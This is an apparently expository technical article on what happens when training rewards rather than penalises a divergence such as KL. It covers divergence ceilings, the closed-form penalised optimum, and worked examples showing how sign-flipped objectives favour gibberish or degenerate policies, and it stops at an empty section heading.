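# Maximising divergences: unbounded objectives, degenerate optima and the ways they are held in check

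## Divergences, and what changes when one is rewarded instead of penalised

A divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and is zero only when they are identical. Machine learning mostly uses divergences as penalties. For example, a developer who trains a language model to please human raters subtracts a multiple of the model's divergence from its earlier version, so that training for high ratings does not ruin its grammar. Some training methods instead add a divergence to the quantity being maximised. Developers do this to make a model forget a text, to teach it from examples of what to avoid, or to obtain several models that behave differently from one another. This changes only one sign in the formula, but it can leave the objective without a maximum, because a divergence cannot fall below zero but many divergences can grow without limit.

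### Measuring the difference

A *policy*, written π, is a probability distribution over outputs or actions. A language model's outputs are texts, which it generates one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens.

The *reference*, written q, is the fixed distribution from which we measure the policy's difference. It is often the model from before the current round of training. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, instead uses the older saved copy of the model that generated the training data, because in large training systems the machines that generate text run some steps behind the machine that learns from it.

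The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives more than zero probability. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) notes that a standard language model has full support. The model's last step is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities and never returns an exact zero, so every possible text, even gibberish, has some probability, though it may be extremely small.

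Probabilities that small are easier to compare as logarithms. The *surprisal* of an outcome is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for an outcome that is certain, 0.69 for a coin toss, and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million event. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. *Entropy*, H(π), is the average surprisal of the policy's outputs under the policy's own probabilities, and it is large when the policy spreads its probability widely. *Cross-entropy*, H(π, q), is the average surprisal of those outputs under q's probabilities.

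The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the gap between the two:

KL(π‖q) = H(π, q) − H(π) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/q(y)).

Suppose a model can only answer "yes" or "no". The reference gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, while the policy gives each 0.5. Under the reference, "no" has a surprisal of 2.30 and "yes" has a surprisal of 0.11. The policy gives each answer half the time, so the cross-entropy is the average of the two, 1.204. Subtracting the policy's entropy of 0.693 gives a KL(π‖q) of 0.511.

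Swapping the two distributions changes the result to 0.368, because KL(q‖π) averages over the reference's outputs, of which only a tenth are "no". Mathematicians avoid calling KL a "distance" because of this asymmetry. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the common names *reverse* KL for KL(π‖q), which averages over the distribution in training, and *forward* KL for KL(q‖π), which averages over the fixed distribution.

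### The wider family

Both directions of KL belong to a family called the *f-divergences*. Each member starts from the ratio t = π(y)/q(y), applies a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages the result over the reference:

D(π‖q) = E_q[f(π/q)].

The function f is convex, meaning that its graph never curves downwards. The divergence cannot be negative because the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The average of π/q under q is 1, so the divergence is at least f(1), which is 0.

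*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that π and q give to any single event. The *Jensen–Shannon* divergence is the average of KL(π‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m = (π + q)/2 is the midpoint of the two distributions. Unlike KL, it is symmetric. In the example, m gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3.

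| Measure | f(t) | Value in the yes/no example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖q) | t log t | 0.511 |
| Forward KL, KL(q‖π) | −log t | 0.368 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | 0.400 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ [t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1))] | 0.102 |

Published Jensen–Shannon values are not always comparable, because definitions differ. Go and colleagues omit the factor of one half, so their definition would give 0.204 here.

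The ratio π/q is undefined where q is zero and π is not. For these outcomes, the general definition adds a term equal to the policy's total probability on them multiplied by the slope that f(t) approaches as t grows. That slope is infinite for reverse KL and one half for total variation, which suggests that only some of these divergences have an upper limit.

If a developer minimises a divergence to make π match some target distribution, every measure in the table has the same minimum, because each is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Go and colleagues point out that the choice of measure still matters when the model cannot represent the target exactly, or when one measure gives gradient descent an easier path than another. GX-Chen and colleagues note that a flexible enough model reaches the target with either reverse or forward KL. The textbook habits of "mode seeking" for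 reverse KL (settling on one peak of the target) and "mass covering" for forward KL (spreading over all of them) belong to rigid families of distributions, such as a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks. All of this relies on having a target and a known best value of zero, and a bare reward for being different provides neither.

### The penalised objective and its solution

The most familiar use of KL is in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect human judgements of a model's outputs, fit a reward function r(y) that predicts those judgements, and then train the policy to maximise

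J(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖q),

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a closed form, and *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's output at the moment of generation, derives it in a few lines. The derivation adds an extra unknown λ, a Lagrange multiplier, to enforce the condition that the probabilities sum to one. It then sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

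r(y) − β[log(π(y)/q(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = q(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. In words: take the reference, multiply each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as exponentially tilting the original policy by the reward.

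The derivative of J is zero at π*, and because J is strictly concave, π* is its only maximum. Without concavity, a zero derivative could equally mark a minimum. The expected reward is linear in the probabilities, and KL is strictly convex in them, since each term π log(π/q) has second derivative 1/π, which is positive. J is the first minus the second, so it is strictly concave.

An identity in Zhang makes the same point without calculus. For every policy π,

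J(π) = c − β·KL(π‖π*), with c = β log E_q[exp(r/β)].

To check that π* is optimal, we take the logarithm of its formula, rearrange it to β log(π/π*) = β log(π/q) − r + c, and average over π. This shows that the penalised objective equals c − β KL(π‖π*). Since c does not depend on the policy and KL is never negative, no policy can score above c, and only π* reaches it. Maximising reward under a KL penalty is therefore the same task as minimising the reverse KL to π*, a target the objective defines only implicitly.

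Suppose the yes/no model now receives a reward of 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes". With β = 1, the best policy answers "no" 23% of the time, up from the reference's 10%. With β = 0.1, it does so 99.96% of the time. The even split used above occurs at β ≈ 0.455. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, in general, two outputs are equally likely under the best policy when the difference in their rewards equals β times the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference.

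Their paper also shows that a well-defined solution can be undesirable. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the better output becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. If two outputs have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference, whatever the value of β. A penalised policy can thus lose nearly all its variety by solving the stated problem correctly. Still, the solution exists, is unique, and never gives probability to anything outside the reference's support.

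A forward KL penalty also gives a concave objective. GX-Chen and colleagues find that within the reference's support its solution is βq(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is larger than the highest reward and chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This solution comes from a different family of distributions than the exponential tilt, and it can also put some probability outside the reference's support if the highest rewards lie there.

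The objective is concave in the *probabilities*, but training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and the objective is generally not concave in those weights. So although concavity in the probabilities ensures that there is a definite optimum, π*, training may not reach it.

### Reversing the sign

Now let the divergence count in the policy's favour:

J⁺(π) = E_π[r] + β·KL(π‖q).

A linear function plus a strictly convex one is strictly convex. The dome has become a bowl. The derivation above still runs without complaint, with −β in place of β, and it returns q(y)·exp(−r(y)/β), suitably rescaled. Call this policy π⁻. The identity survives as well, in the form

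J⁺(π) = constant + β·KL(π‖π⁻),

and it shows what has gone wrong: π⁻ is the bottom of the bowl, the worst policy available. In the yes/no example at β ≈ 0.455, π⁻ answers "yes" 98.8% of the time and scores 0.042. A policy that never moved from the reference would score 0.1, and the even split scores 0.733. Anyone who reused the familiar formula with the sign changed would have found the exact policy to avoid.

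The same reversal happens with every f-divergence, because E_q[f(π/q)] is convex in π whenever f is convex. Replacing KL with total variation or Jensen–Shannon therefore does not make the objective concave again. Both the location of the maximum and whether it is finite depend on the divergence.

Developers reverse the sign in several lines of work:

- In *unlearning*, they raise the model's loss on texts it should forget, such as private records or copyrighted books.
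- In training with *negative rewards*, they lower the probability of outputs that a grader has marked as wrong or harmful.
- In the search for *diverse policies*, they reward each policy for behaving differently from the others, so that the group covers more strategies.
- To make a model *hard to copy or transfer*, they train it to stay accurate on its own task while its output probabilities move away from those that would help an imitator, or from the right answers on a task they want to block.

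In unlearning and in training with negative rewards, the formula often contains no divergence at all, only a log-likelihood with an unusual sign. The divergence is there anyway. Written out, forward KL is

KL(q‖π) = −E_q[log π] − H(q).

The entropy H(q) does not depend on the policy. If q is the distribution of the training data, the remaining term is the average negative log-likelihood, the standard loss in language modelling. Ordinary training therefore minimises the forward KL from the data to the model. *Efficient Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Probabilistic Models* (2012) sets out this textbook equivalence in general, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) states that, for language models, maximising log-likelihood is the same as minimising cross-entropy.

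Maximising the loss on a set of texts, which makes them less likely, has exactly the same gradient as maximising the forward KL from the distribution they come from. In the yes/no example, the policy's average loss on the reference's answers is 0.693, of which 0.368 is forward KL and 0.325 is the entropy of q. Training can change only the forward KL. The reference here is the text to be forgotten, not an earlier version of the model, though the two are easy to confuse when both appear in the same objective.

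The equivalence requires the texts to come from a fixed source. If the texts are sampled from the policy and training pushes down all their log-probabilities equally, the updates average to zero, because the expected gradient of log π under π is zero. Go and colleagues use the same fact to subtract a constant from the reward without biasing their gradient estimates. With fixed texts, the updates do not cancel, and each step that lowers the texts' average log-likelihood raises the forward KL by the same amount.

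## Which divergences have an upper limit

Training that rewards a divergence maximises a convex objective, and how large that objective can get depends on the divergence. KL has no upper limit, but several other common f-divergences do, including total variation, which never exceeds 1. Two limits of the function f determine whether a given f-divergence is bounded.

### The range theorem

Write f(0) for the value that f(t) approaches as t falls to zero, and s for the value that f(t)/t approaches as t grows. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses the name *maximal slope* for s, since the slope of a convex function never decreases. Either number may be infinite. The theorem is

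0 ≤ D(π‖q) ≤ f(0) + s,

and D equals the upper value, its *ceiling*, whenever π and q have disjoint supports, so that no outcome is possible under both.

*A Note on Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2018) credits this "range of values theorem" to the information theorist Igor Vajda. In *On Metric Divergences of Probability Measures*, Vajda adds that if the upper limit is finite, only distributions with disjoint supports reach it. For detailed proofs he cites Imre Csiszár, who introduced f-divergences in the 1960s, and his own work with Friedrich Liese. In *On Divergences and Informations in Statistics and Information Theory* (2006), Vajda and Liese used a generalised Taylor expansion to give new proofs of the basic properties of f-divergences.

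A simpler argument needs only a straight line. Suppose that the ratio t = π/q never exceeds some number b. Because f is convex, its graph between t = 0 and t = b lies on or below the line joining its two end points. That line starts at height f(0) and has slope (f(b) − f(0))/b. The divergence is the average of f(t) under q, so it is at most the average height of the line. The average of t under q is 1, so the average height is simply the height at t = 1:

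D(π‖q) ≤ f(0) + (f(b) − f(0))/b.

As b grows, the slope rises towards s and the bound rises towards f(0) + s.

For each remaining outcome, to which q gives zero probability, the general definition adds π·s. Butucea, Delmas and colleagues (2026), in *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas*, explain that if the zero is replaced with a small ε, the outcome's term ε·f(π/ε) tends to π·s as ε approaches 0. This is the most that the steepest possible line would allow, so the bound still holds.

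The divergence equals its upper bound when the policy and the reference have disjoint supports. Every outcome the reference can produce then has a ratio of 0, and together these outcomes contribute f(0). All of the policy's probability lies where q is zero, and it contributes s. Butucea and colleagues also prove that, if f is finite for all positive t, every value between 0 and the upper bound occurs for some pair of distributions.

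Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f does not change the divergence, because t − 1 averages to zero. It lowers f(0) and raises s by the same amount, or the reverse, so the upper limit, f(0) + s, also stays the same. For example, total variation can be defined by f(t) = ½|t − 1|, with f(0) = s = ½, or by f(t) = max(t − 1, 0), with f(0) = 0 and s = 1.

### The ceilings of common measures

| Measure | f(t) | f(0) | s | Ceiling |
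| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖q) | t log t | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Forward KL, KL(q‖π) | −log t | ∞ | 0 | ∞ |
| Jeffreys (the sum of both KLs) | (t − 1) log t | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Pearson chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Neyman chi-squared | (t − 1)²/t | ∞ | 1 | ∞ |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ [t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1))] | ½ log 2 | ½ log 2 | log 2 ≈ 0.693 |
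| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Le Cam | (t − 1)²/(2t + 2) | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Alpha-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | [t^α − αt − (1 − α)] / (α(α − 1)) | 1/α | 1/(1 − α) | 1/(α(1 − α)) |

*f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) splits the divergence into three parts, which show what each limit means. The first part covers the outcomes that both distributions can produce. The second is f(0) times the reference's probability on outcomes that the policy has dropped, and the third is s times the policy's probability on outcomes that the reference lacks. The reward for dropping one of the reference's outcomes is therefore unlimited if f(0) is infinite, and the reward for producing an outcome that the reference lacks is unlimited if s is infinite. Reverse KL has only the infinite s and forward KL only the infinite f(0), so rewarding one encourages different behaviour from rewarding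 the other.

Constant factors in the definitions change the upper limits. Many authors halve the squared Hellinger distance, which lowers its limit from 2 to 1, while Vajda doubles it, which raises the limit to 4. Vajda also omits the factor of one half from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so its limit is 2 log 2, about 1.386. When a divergence is used as a reward with weight β, switching conventions has the same effect as changing β.

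The alpha-divergences connect the bounded measures to KL. *Differential Geometrical Theory of Statistics* (2016) gives the formula

D_α(π‖q) = (1 − Σ π^α q^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)),

written here as a sum. Between α = 0 and α = 1, the sum is zero for disjoint supports and positive otherwise, which gives the ceiling directly. The lowest ceiling is 4, at α = ½. It is 11.1 at α = 0.9 and 101 at α = 0.99, and it goes to infinity as α approaches 1, where the measure becomes reverse KL. As α approaches 0, the measure becomes forward KL and the ceiling again goes to infinity. Outside the interval from 0 to 1 there is no ceiling.

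A bounded divergence can have an unbounded counterpart. The Rényi divergence, which is not itself an f-divergence, takes the logarithm of the sum used in the alpha-divergence and divides it by α − 1. For α between 0 and 1, it increases whenever the alpha-divergence does, so the two rank all policies in the same order against a given reference. But the Rényi divergence is infinite when the distributions have disjoint supports, because the sum is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. If the divergence is the whole objective, replacing the unbounded version with the bounded one does not change which policy is best. The bound matters when the objective includes another term, such as a task reward, that an infinite bonus would outweigh.

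### What a large value proves

A finite ceiling also makes large values easier to interpret. Butucea and colleagues derive a sharper form of the upper bound:

D(π‖q) ≤ (f(0) + s) × total variation.

In the yes/no example, where the reference answers "no" 10% of the time and the policy 50%, total variation is 0.4. Jensen–Shannon can be at most 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.277, and is actually 0.102. The same bound implies that if Jensen–Shannon is at 90% of its maximum of 0.693, total variation is at least 0.9, so the two distributions barely overlap.

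KL gives no such guarantee. Sason and Verdú note that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while the KL between them is arbitrarily large. Suppose the yes/no policy's probability of answering "no" falls to 10^−100. Total variation is then 0.1, because the policy has moved only a tenth of the probability, and Jensen–Shannon is about 0.036. But forward KL is 22.7. Reverse KL is 0.105, so the two directions differ by a factor of more than 200. *On Pairs of f-divergences and their Joint Range* (2010) shows that this factor has no limit, because any two positive numbers are the forward and reverse KL of some pair of distributions.

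When a developer rewards KL, the measured KL can therefore rise without much change in the policy's behaviour. The increase may come entirely from making one already unlikely answer even less likely.

### Mixing the policy into the reference

There is a simple way to put a ceiling on reverse KL. Instead of comparing the policy with q, compare it with a mixture that contains a share λ of the policy itself:

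KL(π‖λπ + (1 − λ)q).

This divergence is often called a *skewed* KL. The mixture gives every outcome at least λ times the policy's probability, so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 1/λ, and the divergence is at most log(1/λ). The divergence reaches this maximum when the policy's support is disjoint from q's.

The ceiling on the skewed KL is 0.693 for λ = ½, 4.61 for λ = 0.01, and only 13.8 for λ equal to one in a million. A small λ barely changes moderate values. In the yes/no example, reverse KL is 0.511, and skewing lowers it to 0.493 with λ = 0.01 and to 0.087 with λ = ½. Jensen–Shannon averages two skewed KLs with λ = ½, which also explains why its ceiling is log 2.

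The same method caps some other divergences, but not all. Vajda shows that comparing π with the half-and-half mixture turns any f-divergence into another f-divergence. Applying the range theorem to his formula gives a ceiling of ½ f(0) + ½ f(2). This ceiling doesn't depend on the slope s, so Pearson chi-squared, for which s is infinite, now has a ceiling of 1. The ceiling is still infinite when f(0) is. KL(mixture‖π) is therefore unbounded, because the policy can give almost no probability to an outcome that q keeps in the mixture. To cap forward KL, a developer has to mix q into π and use KL(q‖λq + (1 − λ)π), which again cannot exceed log(1/λ).

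### Language models: a limit that grows with length

Ordinary language models have full support, so their supports are never disjoint. If the length of the texts is limited, there are also only finitely many of them, and one has the smallest probability under the reference, min q. No ratio π/q can exceed 1/min q. Putting b = 1/min q and f(t) = t log t into the straight-line bound gives

KL(π‖q) ≤ log(1/min q).

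For the yes/no model this is log 10, or 2.30. So rewarding reverse KL gives a language model a finite best score if the length is limited, but the size of that score is a problem.

Suppose the reference gives some token a probability of 10^−8 at every step. If it gives its most likely token a probability near 1, the unlikely token's *logit*, its score before the softmax, is about 18.4 lower. The unlikely token's surprisal is about 18.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A text of 100 such tokens has a probability of 10^−800 under the reference and a surprisal of about 1,842 nats, which is also the reverse KL of a policy that always produces this text. At 1,000 tokens, the reverse KL is about 18,421 nats. Sequence-level Jensen–Shannon, which compares the probabilities of whole texts, stays below 0.693 nats at either length.

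Such numbers can still produce a large bonus when the weight is small. At β = 0.001, the common *penalty* strength mentioned earlier, the 100-token text earns a bonus of 1.84, which is more than the maximum score from a grader that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A less confident reference would not help much either. The least likely of n outcomes has a probability of at most 1/n, so the limit on reverse KL is never below log n. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is at least 11.5 nats per token, or 1,151 over 100 tokens, even if the reference chose every token uniformly at random. Sason and Verdú quote a finer bound by Csiszár and Talata for finite sets of outcomes, which limits KL to 4/min q times the square of total variation, but this excludes almost nothing when min q is 10^−800 or less.

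Bounded measures can also grow with length if a developer computes them for each token and sums the results. Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most 0.693 per token, so its sum over 100 tokens can reach 69.3. Skewed KL adds up in the same way. A bound can also be too high to matter in practice. The alpha-divergence with α = 0.999, for example, is formally bounded, but it is about 842 for the policy that always produces the 100-token text above.

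Forward KL has no upper limit, not even one that depends on length, although it is finite at every step of training. Reverse KL is limited because it divides by the reference's probabilities, which are fixed, but forward KL divides by the policy's probabilities, which training can push arbitrarily close to zero. Forward KL can grow without limit even with only two possible outputs. When the yes/no policy gives "no" a probability of 10^−10, forward KL is 1.98, and each further tenfold reduction in that probability adds another 0.23.

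## Which policy maximises a divergence

A ceiling limits how much a policy can gain by differing from the reference, but many policies might come close to that ceiling. For reverse KL, the best policy always produces the same output. Unless the weight β is small, that output is usually one the reference almost never produces.

### The corner argument

With three possible outputs, the set of all policies is a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always gives the same output, and every other point is a mixture of the corners. For example, a policy that outputs A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is 0.7 times the corner "always A" plus 0.3 times the corner "always B". With four outputs the set is a tetrahedron, and for any finite number of outputs every policy is still a corner or a mixture of corners.

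The objective J⁺(π) = E_π[r] + β·KL(π‖q) is convex, so its value at a mixture is at most the weighted average of its values at the corners:

J⁺(π) ≤ Σ π(y)·J⁺(always y) ≤ max over y of J⁺(always y).

No policy can have a higher divergence than the best corner of the probability simplex. *Optimally approximating exponential families* (Rauh, 2011) applies this argument to KL alone and obtains the limit found earlier, log(1/min q).

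At a corner the sum in KL has a single term, log(1/q(y)), so the score is

J⁺(always y) = r(y) − β log q(y),

which is the output's reward plus β times its surprisal under the reference. The best policy always produces the output for which this number is largest. For a language model, an output is a whole text, so the best policy has one fixed text for each prompt.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that a policy trained only for expected reward should put all its probability on the highest-scoring text. If several texts share the top score, any mixture of them is equally good. Adding a KL bonus changes which text is optimal. It also rules out mixtures, because KL is strictly convex and a mixture of two equally good single-text policies therefore scores lower than either.

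Part of this holds for every f-divergence. The divergence of "always y" from q is

f(0) + (f(b) − f(0))/b, with b = 1/q(y).

This is the straight-line bound from the range theorem, and it never decreases as q(y) gets smaller. So if the divergence is the whole objective and the set of outputs is finite, always producing the reference's least likely output is optimal under every f-divergence, bounded or not. The choice of divergence starts to matter when a task reward competes with the divergence bonus.

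### Four responses

Suppose a model has four possible responses to a prompt. A and B are good, C is poor and D is gibberish.

| Response | q | Reward | Surprisal | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.51 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.2 | 2.31 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 6.91 | 0.69 | 1.38 |

The scores of A and D are equal when 1 + 0.511β = 6.908β, which gives β ≈ 0.156. The best policy always answers A below that value and always answers D above it. No value of β makes the optimum mostly A with a little variety.

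B never wins at any β, though a developer who wants some novelty might expect it to at intermediate values, because it is a good answer and less common than A. Each response's score, plotted against β, is a straight line that starts at its reward and has a slope equal to its surprisal. The lines for A and D cross at a score of 1.080, where B scores 0.988 and C scores 0.56. B would need a reward of about 0.892 to reach the crossing point. With a reward of 0.9 it would win, but only for β between about 0.144 and 0.158.

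With the usual sign, the same weight, β = 0.156, gives a reasonable policy. The penalised optimum answers A about 88% of the time, B about 12%, and D fewer than three times in a million.

### Rare outputs and lost randomness

KL is cross-entropy minus entropy, so the objective splits into

J⁺(π) = E_π[r − β log q] − β·H(π).

Rewarding the cross-entropy favours outputs that are rare under the reference. The entropy now has a minus sign, so the objective also penalises randomness. At the crossing point, an even mixture of A and D has an average score of 1.080, but the entropy penalty of β log 2, or 0.108, reduces this to 0.972, below even "always B".

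Rewarding KL to get a variety of policies therefore penalises variety within each policy, which is why *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) uses cross-entropy instead.

The entropy term also affects training. Korbak and colleagues rewrite the penalised objective as an ordinary expected reward, where each output y has reward r(y) + β(log q(y) − log π(y)). Reversing the sign of the penalty changes this reward to r(y) + β log(π(y)/q(y)), so an output's bonus grows as the policy produces it more often.

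As a result, every corner is a local maximum, including "always C". Moving a small probability ε from a corner's output to another output changes the average score by ε times a fixed difference, but it also adds at least ε log(1/ε) of entropy. For small enough ε, the entropy penalty is larger than any gain in average score. At β = 0.2, "always D" scores 0.28 more than "always A", but a mixture of the two scores less than "always A" until D has nearly half the probability.

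So training can reach a policy other than the best one. In this example, training that starts at q and follows the exact gradient of J⁺ moves towards A for any β. At the start, π/q is 1 for every response, so the KL bonus is zero and only the rewards matter. A has the highest reward, so its ratio rises above 1 while D's falls below 1, and the bonus then widens the gap.

If the developer rewards cross-entropy instead, D has a bonus of 6.91β from the first step. The objective is then linear in the probabilities, so it has no inferior local maxima, and for β above 0.156 following the exact gradient leads to D. Real training estimates its gradients from samples and changes the probabilities of many texts at once, so it may not follow either path. The corner argument gives the best policy under the stated objective, which a strong enough optimiser would reach.

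### Longer gibberish needs less weight

The weight at which D overtakes A is

β = (r(A) − r(D)) / (log q(A) − log q(D)),

the difference in reward divided by the difference in surprisal. Because the surprisal of gibberish grows with its length, this threshold falls. Suppose D consists of n tokens, each with a probability of 0.001 under the reference, and that A stays as it was.

| Tokens in D | Surprisal of D | β above which D wins |
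| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.156 |
| 10 | 69 | 0.0146 |
| 100 | 691 | 0.00145 |
| 1,000 | 6,908 | 0.000145 |

At β = 0.001, gibberish scores higher once it is 145 tokens long. A weight that looks negligible in tests on short answers can therefore be far too large for long ones.

Longer sensible answers are also less likely, which slows the fall in the threshold but does not stop it. If A also had 100 tokens, with an average surprisal of 2 nats per token, D would still win above β ≈ 0.002. Dividing the bonus by the number of tokens would remove most of the effect of length, but the rarest tokens would still get the largest bonus.

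If texts can have any length, even reverse KL has no maximum. For any text, there is a longer one that the reference is less likely to produce, so no corner (a policy that always produces the same text) is best. Rauh restricts his analysis to finite sets because the corresponding divergence is usually unbounded on infinite sets.

### Forward KL

The corner argument is much less informative about forward KL. Under the definition of KL in *Finding the Maximizers of the Information Divergence from an Exponential Family* (2009), KL(q‖π) is infinite whenever the policy assigns zero probability to a response that the reference can produce.

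Removing D from the reference and rescaling the rest gives a policy that answers A 60.06% of the time, B 30.03% and C 9.91%. Its total variation from q is only 0.001, since the original model gives D about once in a thousand samples on average. Yet its forward KL from q is infinite, as is that of "always A", "always D" and every mixture that leaves out at least one response. All of them have the same infinite score under E_π[r] + β·KL(q‖π), whatever their rewards and however small β is, so a policy that has dropped D can divide its probability among A, B and C in any way without changing its score.

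A softmax model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the policies remain distinguishable during training. Forward KL weights each response by its probability under the reference. When π(A) is already small, cutting it by another factor of ten adds about 1.38 to the divergence, while the same cut to π(D) adds 0.0023. The largest gains therefore come from suppressing the reference's common outputs. Reverse KL is largest for a policy that produces the reference's rarest outputs. The probability freed by suppressing A could go to B, so suppressing A does not by itself lead to gibberish, but the infinite reward is the same if that probability goes to D.

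### Why unlikely text is mostly gibberish

The example assumes that the rarest response is nonsense. For real language models this is nearly always true of the rarest texts, partly because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens. If ordinary prose has a surprisal of about 2 nats per token, or 200 nats for the whole text, then at most e^200 texts (about 10^87) can be at least that likely, because probabilities sum to one. Almost all the others are random strings of tokens.

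Training adds to this, because a language model's loss on an observed word goes to infinity as the probability it gave that word goes to zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, argue that models therefore give every word a little probability in every context. They describe a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution, an assumption they call idealised. If smoothing accounts for at most 20% of the mixture and there are 50,000 words, a word that could never occur in a given context gets a probability of at most about four in a million. A bonus for surprisal is largest for such words.

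One such word can also spoil the text after it. Hewitt and colleagues built a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four and smoothed it with the uniform distribution. Once it sampled a word that its training data did not support, the new context was absent from that data too, and the model produced strings such as "ruled restrainedcombeblow uncle cowork". To prevent this, developers often exclude the least likely words at each step of generation, but these are the words that maximising surprisal selects.

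However, a sentence can be improbable without being ungrammatical. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) finds that all the models it examines give grammatical sentences a higher probability, on average, than their ungrammatical counterparts. But probability also depends on what a sentence is about. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

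Hu and colleagues pooled unrelated English sentences and tried to separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical by probability, with poor results. Neither of two models scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, even after corrections for length and word frequency. They also point out that grammatical sentences have no maximum length, so infinitely many of them are less likely than any given ungrammatical one. But their test sentences were mostly short and close to normal English, so the overlap they found is weak evidence about the least likely strings of a fixed length.

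Some rare outputs are useful. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, studied models learning to solve mathematics problems. The low-probability tokens included words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can start a new line of reasoning, and irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine". The useful words had a higher average probability than the irrelevant ones throughout training.

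Huang and colleagues' method protects rare tokens from suppression, but only if their probability exceeds 2% of the most likely token's. When they removed this filter, accuracy collapsed. They also tried an entropy bonus, which raises the probability of rare tokens whether or not they make sense. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 48.6% to 23.3% for one model and from 57.4% to 50.4% for another. This is only indirect evidence about rewarding divergence, because an entropy bonus makes a policy more random, while a KL bonus makes it less so. But it suggests that the useful rare tokens are moderately rare and that the rarest ones are mostly noise.

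Whole texts show a similar pattern. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022), people rated stories and summaries more highly when their surprisal was close to the model's entropy. The most probable texts were often dull, so a little extra surprisal could improve them. But most of the low-rated texts were too predictable, so the study provides less evidence about texts that are too surprising.

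A bonus for surprisal can therefore favour a good answer over a limited range of β. We can add a fifth response, E, to the four-response model. E is an unusual but sensible answer with a reward of 0.95 and a probability of 0.001, subtracted from C's probability. If the gibberish is 10 tokens long, E is the best choice for β between about 0.008 and 0.015. A is best below that range, and the gibberish is best above it. If the gibberish is 19 or more tokens long, no value of β makes E the best choice.

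### Three separate faults

Forward KL has no finite maximum in the four-response example, and neither does reverse KL when texts can have any length. In both cases, training can keep raising the score without limit, and the growing divergence bonus eventually outweighs any bounded task reward. Capping the divergence prevents this, and for reverse KL, limiting text length does too.

An objective can also have a finite maximum at a useless policy. With four responses and β = 0.2, the reverse KL objective has a single best policy, which scores 1.38 and always produces gibberish. Because the score is finite, a stable training run that found this policy would show no numerical sign of a problem. A cap on the divergence helps here only if it makes the bonus for gibberish small compared with the reward for a good answer.

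The remaining problem is that many policies can tie for the maximum. With a uniform reference and no task reward, every corner has the same KL. Rauh describes a larger tie, which arises when a policy has to differ from a whole family of distributions and its divergence is the KL to the nearest member. For example, if the four responses are paired as {A, B} and {C, D}, and the family contains every distribution that splits its probability evenly within each pair, the largest possible divergence is log 2. Any policy that uses at most one response from each pair reaches this maximum, including "always A", "always D" and any mixture of the two, because the nearest member of the family gives each pair the same total probability as the policy does.

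This kind of tie is the easiest fault to fix, because any task reward that prefers A, however small its weight, makes "always A" the only maximum. A finite task reward cannot break the tie under forward KL, because the tied policies all have an infinite score and adding a finite reward leaves them equal.

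## Gradient ascent on text a model should forget

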